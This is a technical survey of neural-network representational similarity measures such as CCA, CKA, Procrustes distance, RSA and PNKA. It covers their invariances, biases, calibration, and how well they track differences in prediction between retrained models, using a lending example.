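A score is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to either matrix leaves the score unchanged. Every score below is invariant to reordering the neurons. Most are also invariant to rotation, and some are invariant to stretching, which scales some directions more than others.

Klabunde and colleagues describe a dispute over which transformations should leave a similarity score unchanged. Raghu and colleagues argued that a score should be invariant to every invertible linear transformation, because the next layer can undo any of them. Kornblith and colleagues replied that training is not invariant to such transformations. They also pointed out that if a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, these transformations can turn almost any representation into any other, so a score with this invariance would rate almost all representations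 as identical.

### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) forms a weighted sum of the neurons in each network and chooses the weights to make the two sums correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max over w, w′ of ⟨Rw, R′w′⟩ / (‖Rw‖ ‖R′w′‖)

It then finds the most strongly correlated pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until it has one correlation for each neuron in the narrower layer. The usual score is the average of these correlations. In the rotated example, both correlations are 1 because each neuron in one network is a weighted sum of the neurons in the other.

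CCA gives equal weight to all directions, whether the activations vary a lot along them or barely at all. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first runs a principal component analysis on each layer and keeps just enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99 percent. It then applies CCA to those components. Stretching the activations along a low-variance direction can increase the variance enough for SVCCA to keep that direction, so SVCCA is not invariant to every linear transformation.

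Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

PWCCA = α₁ρ₁ + … + α_dρ_d, with α_i proportional to Σ_j |⟨Rw_i, r_j⟩|

where r_j is the column of neuron j. A weighted sum that closely follows many of the first network's neurons counts for more. If the correlations are 0.9 and 0.1 and their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, PWCCA is 0.74, while the plain average is 0.5. The weights come from only one of the networks, so exchanging the networks can change the score.

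### Procrustes distance

The orthogonal Procrustes distance measures what remains after rotating or reflecting one representation to fit the other as closely as possible:

min over Q of ‖RQ − R′‖ = √(‖R‖² + ‖R′‖² − 2‖RᵀR′‖_*)

Here ‖R‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, so the calculation requires no search over rotations. In the example, the distance between the two matrices is 2.16 before rotation and 0 after it. Centring both matrices and scaling them to the same overall size removes the effects of shifts and scale.

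### Comparing the inputs with each other

Another group of scores measures how similar the inputs' activations are to each other within each network, then checks whether these similarities match across the two networks, without directly comparing one network's activations with the other's.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, has three steps:

1. In each network, calculate the distance between every pair of inputs.
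2. Put the n(n − 1)/2 distances for each network in a list, using the same order of pairs.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists, usually from their ranks.

Replacing the distances with another measure changes which transformations leave the score unchanged. Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who introduced RSA, used the correlation between two inputs' activations, and rotating the activations can change that correlation.

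Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses products instead of distances. The matrix K = RRᵀ has one row and one column per input, and each entry multiplies two inputs' activations neuron by neuron and adds up the results. With K′ = R′R′ᵀ,

CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

The numerator also equals ‖RᵀR′‖², which is proportional to the sum of the squared covariances between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other. CKA therefore takes every such pair of neurons into account.

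Nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at which inputs are close together. For each input, it finds the k nearest other inputs in each network and calculates the share that both lists contain, then averages over the inputs. If k is 10 and the lists have 6 inputs in common, the overlap is 0.6. (A variant called Jaccard similarity divides by the 14 inputs that appear in either list, which gives 0.43.)

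Representation topology divergence is one of a family of measures that connect nearby inputs into a graph or similar structure in each network, then compare the overall shapes of these structures.

The table shows which changes leave each score the same. Here, RSA and neighbour overlap use Euclidean distance, and Procrustes distance omits centring and scaling.

| Score | Reordering | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Shift | Any invertible linear map |
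|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| PWCCA | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes distance | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| RSA | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Neighbour overlap | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

PWCCA doesn't depend on the order of the neurons, because its weights are sums over all of them, although Klabunde and colleagues list it as sensitive to reordering. PWCCA equals 1 whenever one layer is an invertible linear transformation of the other, because all the correlations are then 1 and the weights make no difference. For other pairs of layers, rotating the first network's layer can change the weights and therefore the score.

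Applying the scores to two altered copies of the four-input layer shows how much the choice of score matters. One copy is the rotated layer. The other has the first neuron's activations doubled, which a readout could undo by halving its weight on that neuron.

| Comparison with the original | Rotated by 45 degrees | First neuron doubled |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.86 |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 2 |
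| RSA | 1 | 0.87 |
| Overlap of two nearest neighbours | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation of paired neurons | 0.71 | 1 |
| Neurons in the same on/off state | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The neuron-by-neuron comparisons show a difference only in the rotated copy, while CKA, Procrustes distance and RSA show one only in the stretched copy. CKA can therefore be 1 even when different neurons are on, and rescaling a single neuron can be enough to lower it to 0.86.

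### Many neurons and few inputs

Unrelated layers can have high similarity scores when there are few inputs. CCA is the clearest example. With three inputs and two neurons per layer, the CCA score is 1 for almost any two sets of activations, because two adjustable weights can fit three centred values exactly.

CKA rises more gradually. Suppose both layers have d neurons with independent, normally distributed activations of variance 1. No neuron in one layer is related to any neuron in the other, but in a sample of n inputs the covariances won't be exactly zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the squares of these d² chance covariances add up to d²/(n − 1) on average. The same calculation for a layer compared with itself gives d + d(d + 1)/(n − 1). Dividing the first by the second gives

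CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

With 1,000 neurons, two unrelated layers therefore score about 0.91 on 100 inputs, 0.50 on 1,000 and 0.09 on 10,000. Real neurons are correlated, so a real layer behaves like one with fewer neurons, and its score is usually inflated less.

The products in K also explain the effect. When there are many neurons, an input's product with itself is much larger than its products with other inputs, so the large values lie on the diagonal of K in both networks. This shared pattern raises the CKA score, although it shows only that every input resembles itself.

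Neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline, because it never counts an input as its own neighbour. Gröger and colleagues prove that the average overlap between unrelated layers is k/(n − 1), whatever the number of neurons. With k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

Comparing deeper networks also makes a high score more likely to arise by chance. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 30 layers each give 900 scores, compared with 100 for two 10-layer networks, and the highest of 900 will tend to be larger even if all the scores reflect chance.

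### Calibrating a score by shuffling the inputs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems with a permutation test:

1. Calculate the score s for the two matrices.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that each input in one network is matched with a random input in the other, and recalculate the score. Repeat this many times (200 in their tests).
3. Sort all the scores, including the original, and find the threshold τ that about 95 percent of them don't exceed.
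4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

If the raw score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.52, the calibrated score is 0.17. A perfect score of 1 stays 1. When the researchers report the best score among many pairs of layers, they apply the same shuffle to every layer and take the best score for each shuffle, so the threshold accounts for picking the best pair. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the best still gave inflated results.

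Gröger and colleagues used this method to re-examine the well-known Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if one learns from images and another from text. Gröger's team repeated the comparison with 1,024 images and their captions and 204 pairs of vision and language models. Some models had eight times as many neurons in a layer as there were images. At that ratio, the formula above gives a CKA of 0.89 for unrelated layers.

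They calculated each score's correlation with the language models' performance ranking. A high correlation means that the better a language model performs, the more its representations of the captions resemble vision models' representations of the images.

| Score | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

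Much of the apparent convergence in CKA and Procrustes distance was due to model size. The trend in neighbour overlap remained after accounting for size, and it also appeared when the researchers compared language models with video models. They conclude that networks increasingly place the same inputs close together, but that the distances between inputs are not becoming more similar. This conclusion is weaker than the original claim but compatible with it.

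For a flipped prediction, the variation between training runs on unchanged data is a better baseline than the shuffled one. The shuffled baseline shows how similar two layers would be if they had nothing in common, and a network and its retrained version easily exceed it because they have a lot in common. Inflation should also be similar for networks of the same design compared on the same inputs, so it matters less when an analyst compares scores between networks trained on different datasets with scores between networks trained from different seeds.

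### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Shuffling doesn't remove similarity that comes from the inputs. Two nearly identical photographs will have similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, trained or not. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of two ResNet-18 image classifiers after making large random changes to all their weights. The CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for a pre-trained ResNet-18 and its fine-tuned version, which should have much more in common. They used only 20 images, which may also have raised both scores.

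The correction calculates a similarity matrix K₀ from the raw inputs and uses linear regression to subtract the part of each network's K that K₀ explains. CKA then compares the remainders. The score fell to 0.43 for the randomised networks and 0.72 for the fine-tuned pair.

In a larger test, they checked whether CKA could distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of randomised ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified either none or 28 percent of the trained pairs, depending on how they had randomised the weights. The corrected version identified all of the trained pairs. In the last two blocks, neither version identified any.

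### Why CKA cannot be free of bias

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator when the analyst sees only a sample of the neurons. An unbiased estimator gives the right answer on average over repeated samples.

Their proof needs just two kinds of neuron, which respond to the inputs in unrelated ways. Every neuron in one system is of the first kind. In the other system, a share p is of the first kind and the rest are of the second. The true CKA is then

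p / √(2p² − 2p + 1)

An analyst who records N neurons from the second system learns only how many are of the first kind. The probability of each possible count is a polynomial in p, so the average value of any estimator is also a polynomial in p. Neither the true CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance, 2 − 2√p, is a polynomial in p, so no estimator of either can have the correct average for every p.

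The alternative they study, centred kernel distance (CKD), avoids the division that causes the trouble in CKA. Its square is

CKD² = ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨K′, K′⟩ − 2⟨K, K′⟩

where each K is first divided by the number of neurons, and the products are averages over pairs of inputs. In the two-kinds example this equals 2(1 − p)², which is a polynomial. The unbiased estimator leaves out every term that compares an input or a neuron with itself. Xiong and colleagues also prove a limit on its variance, which depends on the numbers of inputs and neurons sampled but not on how complex the inputs are. The most efficient way to reduce the error is to sample about as many neurons as inputs.

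They don't present CKD as a better score in general. It has no fixed maximum, and doubling all of a layer's activations changes it, even if the next layer halves its weights to compensate. The impossibility proof also matters less for artificial networks than for brains, because an analyst can record every neuron in an artificial layer and sample only the inputs. The proof doesn't cover that case, but CKA is usually still somewhat biased there, because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased.

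Sampling neurons can also make CKA too low. By both papers' calculations, two layers of independent random activations have a CKA of about 0.5 when there are as many inputs as neurons. Gröger and colleagues would consider this too high, because they treat the recorded neurons as the whole layer and the layers are unrelated, which makes the correct answer 0. Xiong and colleagues would consider it too low, because they treat the neurons as samples from two much larger populations. In both populations, every input is equally different from every other, so the correct answer is 1.

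### A change confined to one input

Even an accurate layer-wide score can miss the change that an analyst wants to explain. Suppose a layer of two neurons processes 1,000 inputs, with 250 at each of the four points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). After retraining, one input has moved from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) and the other 999 have not moved. If the logit is the sum of the two activations, it has changed from 2 to −2 for this input, so its prediction flips. Yet the CKA between the two layers is 0.996, and most researchers would describe layers with that score as nearly identical.

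With n inputs, the CKA in this example is about 1 − 4/n, so it gets closer to 1 as more unaffected inputs are added. Using many inputs is the standard remedy for inflated scores, but it makes a change to one input harder to detect.

Directly comparing an input's two activation vectors doesn't work for independently trained networks. If one layer's activations were the other's rotated by 90 degrees, every input's two vectors would be perpendicular, even though a readout could undo the rotation. The layers may also have different numbers of neurons.

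### Pointwise normalized kernel alignment

Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, solve this by comparing how an input relates to all the other inputs. Row i of the matrix K contains input i's products with every input. Their score, pointwise normalized kernel alignment (PNKA), is the cosine of the angle between this row and the same row of K′:

PNKA(i) = ⟨K_i, K′_i⟩ / (‖K_i‖ ‖K′_i‖)

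Like CKA, PNKA is invariant to rotation, uniform scaling and shifts, and doesn't require equal numbers of neurons. In the example above, the input that moved has a PNKA of −0.996. That input used to resemble the inputs at (1, 1) and now resembles those at (−1, −1).

Kolling and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and compared their last hidden layers on 10,000 test images. CKA and the average PNKA were both 0.925, but about 710 images had PNKA scores below 0.85. Networks were more likely to disagree about images with low scores and to misclassify them. The paper shows this as separate distributions for the two groups of images and doesn't report how many of the disagreements were about low-scoring images.

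A low score can also indicate an unusual input. When the researchers blurred or distorted 10 percent of the test images, those images tended to score lower than the rest. An applicant with rare characteristics might therefore have a low PNKA score between any two training runs, whether or not anyone altered the labels. Her score for f and f′ is more informative when compared with her scores for pairs of networks trained on the original data.

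The score also depends on the other inputs. If the activations for most of them change and the applicant's don't, her PNKA can fall. The inflation described earlier also applies, because each row includes the input's product with itself. For unrelated layers of random activations, PNKA is again about d/(n + d). The inflation was negligible in the CIFAR-10 experiment, with 512 neurons and 10,000 images, but it wouldn't be with a few hundred images.

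PNKA can show that a modification did something other than what its designers intended. Kolling and colleagues tested methods for removing gender stereotypes from GloVe, a set of vectors that represent words. One method, GN-GloVe, had raised the share of correct answers from 80.2 to 97.7 percent on a test that checks which pair of words differs most along the direction from "she" to "he". The correct answer is a pair whose meaning includes gender, such as "waiter" and "waitress", not a stereotyped pair such as "doctor" and "nurse". The words that define gender had the lowest PNKA between the old and new vectors, whereas removing stereotypes should have changed the stereotyped words most. The method had mainly strengthened the gender information in the gender-defining words, which improved the test result without removing much from the stereotyped ones.

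PNKA measures change within a layer, so it can't detect changes later in the network. In the lender's network A, where only the head changed, PNKA is 1 for every applicant, even the applicant whose prediction flipped.

### Inputs outside the comparison set

Two layers can have a high similarity score on ordinary inputs and still respond differently to altered ones. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) tested this with two ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. The classifiers' last hidden layers had a CKA of 0.967.

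For each image, the researchers started from random pixels and adjusted them until the first network represented the result almost exactly as it represented the image. They then ran the images and these substitutes through the second network. The CKA between its two sets of activations was only 0.61, and 0.56 with the networks' roles reversed. Many inputs that one network represented almost identically therefore had different representations in the other. The two networks made the same prediction for only 52 percent of the substitutes in one direction and 35 percent in the other.

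Networks trained to resist small malicious changes to images did much better on the substitutes, with a CKA of 0.93 to 0.94, although their CKA on ordinary images (0.937) was slightly lower than the other pair's. Ranking the two pairs by CKA on ordinary images would have put them in the wrong order for this purpose. But the substitutes are artificial images, and an analyst studying a real applicant may care more about realistic changes to her application.

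### Predicting where networks will differ

PNKA needs two networks. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, investigated whether one network's activations are enough to predict which inputs other networks will represent differently. For each image, they found the 50 nearest neighbours in one model and calculated the average share that appeared among the 50 nearest in each of the other models:

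NA(x) = average over the other models m of |N₀(x) ∩ N_m(x)| / 50

They then trained a small network to predict this agreement from only one model's representation of the image. The three models were CLIP, which learns from images and captions, DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and a vision transformer trained on labelled images. On new ImageNet images, the correlation between predicted and measured agreement was 0.71 to 0.75, depending on which model supplied the representation. The predictions accounted for about half the variation in agreement across images.

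Part of this success could come from the first model's own neighbourhoods, since they help determine the agreement being predicted. When Ma and colleagues used CLIP's representation to predict agreement among three other models, the correlation was 0.58. A single model therefore contains some information about other models' disagreements, but less than the main result suggests.

The predictor worked less well on nine other image collections, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.66. Strong random noise also reduced the correlation on ImageNet images to 0.39. A warning of disagreement would be especially useful in these cases. For classifiers built on CLIP, disagreement was also only weakly related to the error in the predicted probabilities, with an average rank correlation of 0.18 for measured disagreement and 0.21 for predicted disagreement.

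If the method worked for repeated training runs, an analyst could estimate how much an applicant's representation would vary between runs without having to train dozens of networks. But Ma and colleagues compared models with different training data and objectives, which may disagree about different inputs than two runs of the same lender's network would. The analyst would first have to train the predictor on agreement between repeated runs, and could use those same runs to measure the applicant's variation directly.

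## Whether similarity scores track differences in prediction

Suppose an applicant's prediction flips after retraining, and the last hidden layers of the old and new networks have a CKA of 0.95. That score helps explain the flip only if similarity scores generally fall as predictions diverge. To test this, researchers calculate a similarity score and a difference in outputs for many pairs of networks, then check whether ranking the pairs from least to most similar gives the same order as ranking them from largest to smallest difference in outputs.

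### Early tests against accuracy

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, began with two simple checks on the language model BERT. The first compared the layers of networks that differed only in their random seeds. A network's seventh layer was further, as measured by PWCCA, from the seventh layer of another network than from any other layer of its own. CKA was less sensitive to the seed.

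In the second check, they deleted the directions along which a layer's activations vary, starting with the least variable. They counted how many they could delete before the similarity score changed by more than the difference between two random seeds. They measured how much accuracy a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the layer's activations, had lost by then. The probe judged whether film reviews were positive, with 80 percent accuracy before any deletions, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

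| Score | Directions deleted before the score registers it | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA tracks differences in prediction poorly because the directions with the most variation dominate it. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons, the first with three times the standard deviation of the second, and the head uses only the second. Setting the second neuron to zero makes the network give every input the same output, yet the CKA between the original and changed layers is 0.994. The Procrustes distance between them, after scaling both to the same size, is 0.32 out of a possible 1.41.

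For the main tests, Ding and colleagues took the most accurate network in a collection as a reference. They measured how far each of the others was from it in accuracy and in representation, and calculated the rank correlation between the two. The results for language models were:

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | film reviews (probe) | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
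| Seed and deleted directions | film reviews (probe) | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

All three scores did well when the researchers compared different layers or removed large parts of a layer. They did much worse when the networks differed only in their random seeds, which is closer to the case of a lender retraining its model. The misleading sentence pairs are a partial exception, perhaps because accuracy on them varied widely, from 0 to nearly 60 percent.

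Accuracy is also a poor guide to churn, so a test against differences in output is more relevant to a flip.

### Correlations with differences in output

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 similarity scores on six tests, using 14 network designs and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. One test measures differences in output directly. For each design and dataset, the researchers took ten networks that differed only in their seeds, giving 45 pairs. They compared the last hidden layers of each pair and measured the pair's churn and the average difference between its predicted probabilities (the Jensen-Shannon divergence).

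The table shows rank correlations with the second of these for one network design and dataset of each kind. A positive number means pairs with more similar representations tended to have more similar outputs.

| Score | Graphs | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| RSA | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
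| PWCCA | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |
| Representation topology divergence | −0.14 | 0.33 | −0.18 |
| One-to-one neuron pairing | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.28 |
| Neuron pairing with shared partners | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.45 |

No score is best in every column. The looser of Li and colleagues' two pairing methods has the highest correlation for images but no relation to output differences for text. For text, the pairs of networks that PWCCA rates as more similar tend to differ more in their outputs. Even a correlation of 0.63 accounts for only about 40 percent of the variation in the ranking. Small differences between the scores mean little because the 45 pairs come from only ten networks.

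Across all six tests, CKA also ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Earlier comparisons are also inconclusive. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes one in which representation topology divergence tracked disagreements between models better than CKA did, the reverse of the result in all three columns above.

A score can also separate families of models well without tracking differences in their predictions. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, tested how well four scores separate families of image models, such as convolutional networks and transformers. RSA did best, with a gap of 3.95 standard deviations between its average similarity within families and its average between them, compared with 2.02 for a score that allows any linear map between the layers. Yet RSA's correlation with output differences was only 0.12 in the *ReSi*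 image example.

Two of the other *ReSi* tests are closer to the question of structural change. For the first, *ReSi* added an artificial clue to the training data that indicated the correct label, more reliably for some groups of networks than for others. Networks trained with a reliable clue should learn to depend on it. The test checks whether networks from the same group have more similar representations than networks from different groups, and a score of 1 means perfect separation. CKA scored 1.00 for graphs and images but only 0.38 for text. The second test groups networks by the share of random labels in their training data, and CKA scored 0.66 for graphs, 0.59 for text and 1.00 for images.

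So for images, CKA distinguished networks that relied on different features, although it was only weakly related to differences in output between networks trained from different random seeds. It may therefore help an analyst who suspects a large change in the training data. It is unclear whether CKA would detect a change to only a few labels, because the groups in the second test differed by at least a quarter of their labels.

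### Combining several layers

All these scores compare one layer with one other layer. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, combine several layers of each network before comparing them. For each layer, they turn the matrix K, which holds the similarities between inputs, into a table of probabilities for a random walk that moves from input to input:

P = (1/n) 11ᵀ + α K

Here n is the number of inputs, 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones, K is centred so that its rows add up to zero, and α is small enough that no entry of P is negative. Every row of P then adds up to 1, and a step to a similar input is more likely than a step to a dissimilar one. Multiplying the matrices of several layers gives a single matrix for the network:

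F = P_L … P_2 P_1

The last step is to compare the two networks' F matrices using CKA or distance correlation, a related measure that normally uses distances instead of products. With a single layer, the method gives the ordinary score.

On the *ReSi* test of output differences, the new method had a correlation of 0.74 for the language model SmolLM2, compared with 0.57 for the best older score. For BERT, its correlation was 0.40, below the best older score's 0.56. On the hardest language tests from Ding and colleagues, it raised the best correlation from 0.24 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numerical reasoning.

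The deepest hidden layers worked best for tracking differences in output, and layers spread across the whole network worked best for tracking differences in accuracy. Including every layer doesn't work, because the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix whose rows are all the same, which contains no information about the inputs.

A correlation of 0.74 is high for this field, but it only describes how well similarity scores rank whole networks. An analyst could use the scores to help guess which of several retrained networks has the most churn, but not to find out which applicants' predictions have flipped or why.

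### Robust networks that disagree

Two networks might represent most inputs alike and differ mainly on the inputs they disagree about, and a similarity score for a whole layer might hide this. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested for this pattern in adversarially robust networks, which learn from images that an algorithm has altered to fool them. Jones and colleagues had earlier found that such networks have very similar representations, and suggested that studying one might be enough to understand the others.

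The main experiment used seven designs of image classifier trained on ImageNet, at robustness levels from 0 (ordinary training) to 3. At each level, the researchers compared the last hidden layers of every available pair of designs. As robustness increased, the representations became more similar on four measures (CKA, Procrustes similarity, neighbour overlap and representation topology divergence), but the networks' predictions for ordinary images agreed less.

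Falling accuracy may partly explain this result. For example, ResNet-18's accuracy dropped from 69.8 percent at level 0 to 53.1 percent at level 3, and less accurate networks can disagree more. But the lower accuracy didn't make the result inevitable, because agreement was well below the maximum that the accuracies allowed. Relative to the range between the lowest and highest possible agreement, agreement actually rose, although the researchers consider the lower limit unrealistic.

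They then took the most robust networks and calculated the scores separately for images on which a pair agreed and images on which it disagreed. If different representations caused the disagreements, the second group should have had clearly lower scores. Instead, the representations of those images were more similar according to CKA, Procrustes similarity and representation topology divergence. Neighbour overlap was lower for those images, but the medians differed by less than one neighbour out of ten.

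Group size might explain part of this reversal. CKA tends to be higher when there are fewer inputs, and the disputed images may have been the smaller group. But these results would explain the disagreements only if the correction for size were large, and the small difference in neighbour overlap makes a large correction unlikely.

In contrast, Kolling and colleagues found that ordinary ResNet-18 classifiers were more likely to disagree about images with low PNKA scores. Their networks shared one architecture and had no adversarial training, and PNKA compares each image with all the others, not only those in its own group. So the link between an input's similarity and its prediction may depend on the networks and the score. Even the link between robustness and similarity was specific to the full ImageNet dataset. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only neighbour overlap was significantly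 correlated with robustness on ordinary images.

### New heads on the same representations

If the hidden representations don't explain the disagreements, the heads are the likely cause. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich removed the heads of the most robust networks, froze everything else, and trained a new linear head for each network on the ImageNet training images.

The new heads agreed more often than the original heads did, in both the robust and the ordinary networks, even though their lower accuracy would normally reduce agreement. The only exceptions were pairs that included ResNet-18, whose new head performed poorly.

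The researchers suggest that the original heads had too little time to converge. Layers near the input tend to settle first during training, so a head spends much of its training adjusting to representations that are still changing. The new heads were trained on fixed representations from the start. Another, simpler reason may be that training a linear head on fixed activations with the usual loss function is a convex problem, so separate runs can't get stuck in poor local solutions.

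A high similarity score does not rule out a structural change. Suppose the last hidden layers of f and f′ both have activations h1 = 2 and h2 = 1.5 for one applicant, and also match for every other applicant. The head of f calculates h1 − 1.5, which gives +0.5 and an acceptance. The head of f′ calculates 1 − h2, which gives −0.5 and a refusal. Every similarity score is perfect and every neuron has the same on/off state, but the decision depends only on the first neuron in f and only on the second in f′.

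A high score for the last hidden layer is therefore consistent with several explanations for the difference in prediction. The head's weights may have changed slightly, as in the lender's network A, or the head may now use different neurons. This applicant's representation may also have changed without affecting the score much, as in the earlier example with 1,000 inputs.

Retraining the heads could help the lender separate these possibilities. An analyst would freeze the hidden layers of f and f′ and train several new heads on each, using the same labelled examples. If all the new heads agree about the applicant, the flip probably came from the original heads. If those trained on f still accept her and those trained on f′ still refuse her, the hidden representations differ in a way that affects the decision about her. The result would be unclear if new heads on the same network disagreed.

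The robust networks show that heads can cause many disagreements even when all the usual similarity scores are high. These networks had different designs but the same training data, so we can't infer from them how often heads cause flips after a change of labels.

### What an ideal head could do

The robust networks might seem to contradict Almudévar and Ortega's result that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. But their definition of functional similarity concerns what ideal heads could predict, not the outputs of the networks' own heads. Their proof has three steps:

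1. Two representations are similar if each contains all the information about the input that the other contains. This is the same as being equally useful for the task of reconstructing the input.
2. Any task with a definite answer for each input is a coarser version of that task, because the input determines the answer.
3. Two representations that are equally useful for one task are also equally useful for any coarser version of it.

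The reverse doesn't hold, because a task may need only part of the information. Two representations could both record whether an applicant is likely to repay, while only one records her age.

In practice, the comparison is limited to simple maps between layers, such as linear ones. Representational similarity is the share of one layer's variance that a map from the other layer can reproduce. Functional similarity is measured by stitching, which feeds one network's representation through a trained map into the other network's head. The resulting accuracy is divided by that network's normal accuracy. Both scores are calculated in each direction, and the lower value is kept for each.

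The researchers tested this on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. As representational similarity approached 1, the chance of an accuracy ratio above 0.95 also approached 1. But many pairs with low representational similarity had equally high ratios. This seems to be partly because representations can differ in details that the task ignores. When they replaced the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader ones, functional similarity was almost always at least as high as before, though the representations were the same. A lender chooses between only two outcomes, so two networks could make equally good lending decisions even if they represent applicants quite differently.

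The experiment on robust networks fits well with this theorem. New heads trained on fixed representations should be closer to the best linear heads than the original heads were, and agreement did rise with the new heads.

The guarantee is of limited use to an analyst because it applies only to perfect similarity, and a layer can lose the direction that a head depends on while its CKA stays at 0.994. The experiments measure accuracy rather than agreement between predictions, and they compare image classifiers only with others of the same broad type. If the representations of f and f′ are equivalent, both heads had access to the same information about the applicant, but the theorem doesn't show that they used it in the same way.

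### Different representations with the same outputs

Low similarity is not good evidence of different predictions either. The clearest case is Braun and colleagues' linear networks, whose hidden representations can change drastically while the output stays the same for every input. They conclude that when networks develop similar representations, this reflects computational advantages, such as tolerance of noise in the weights, and not just that the networks compute the same function.

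Evidence from large trained models is less clear. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on examples of helpful answers, harmless answers or both. At regular intervals, they ran 750 prompts through each model and treated the activations for each prompt as a point in space.

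Persistent homology describes the shape of such a cloud of points. The method connects all points within a given distance of each other, then gradually increases that distance, recording when separate clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in. Comparing the records from two successive checkpoints shows how much the shape has changed. Because the method uses only distances between points, reordering the neurons or rotating the activations doesn't change the result.

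Most of the change came early. In Gemma-3-1B, for example, it peaked at about step 20 of 300. But the three models without earlier instruction training refused about 2 to 3 percent of harmful prompts throughout. The fourth model, Phi-3, had already learned to follow instructions, and its refusal rate rose to between 8 and 40 percent, depending on the examples.

A stable refusal rate is too coarse a measure to show that this large internal change had no effect on behaviour. A model could refuse 3 percent of prompts at two checkpoints and refuse entirely different prompts each time. Malhotra and colleagues found that the models' next-token probabilities did change during fine-tuning, and that the internal change peaked at the same time as the change in probabilities or slightly earlier. The study therefore shows that representations can change while one summary of behaviour stays the same,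 which is a weaker result than Braun and colleagues' exact equality of outputs.

### Setting CKA to a chosen value

CKA can be deliberately raised or lowered while a network's behaviour hardly changes. Davari and colleagues did this by altering the representations in several layers to produce CKA values chosen in advance, according to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues.

A simple example shows how this is possible. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons whose activations all vary equally. Multiplying one neuron's activations by s and dividing its outgoing weights by s leaves every output unchanged. The CKA between the old layer and the new one is

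(s² + 99) / (10 √(s⁴ + 99))

This is 0.80 for s = 3, 0.46 for s = 5 and 0.20 for s = 10. Armenta's random rescaling had a much smaller effect because it changed many neurons moderately, whereas here one neuron comes to dominate the score.

Scaling up one neuron can also make different layers look alike. Suppose two layers share one neuron, and the other 99 in each layer are unrelated. If all the neurons vary equally, the CKA is 0.01, given enough inputs. If the shared neuron's activations are ten times as large as the others in both layers, the CKA is 0.99.

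Ordinary retraining isn't designed to produce such extreme cases, but a few neurons with very large activations could have a similar effect. An analyst can check for this by examining each neuron's variance or by recalculating the score without the most variable neurons.

There is also no fixed CKA value that counts as "similar enough". *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA with stitching results on two image datasets and described CKA values as having no intuitive meaning. It also used substitute images like those of Nanda and colleagues, which one network represents almost exactly as it represents the originals. On these images, CKA could differ considerably from the functional similarity that stitching measured.

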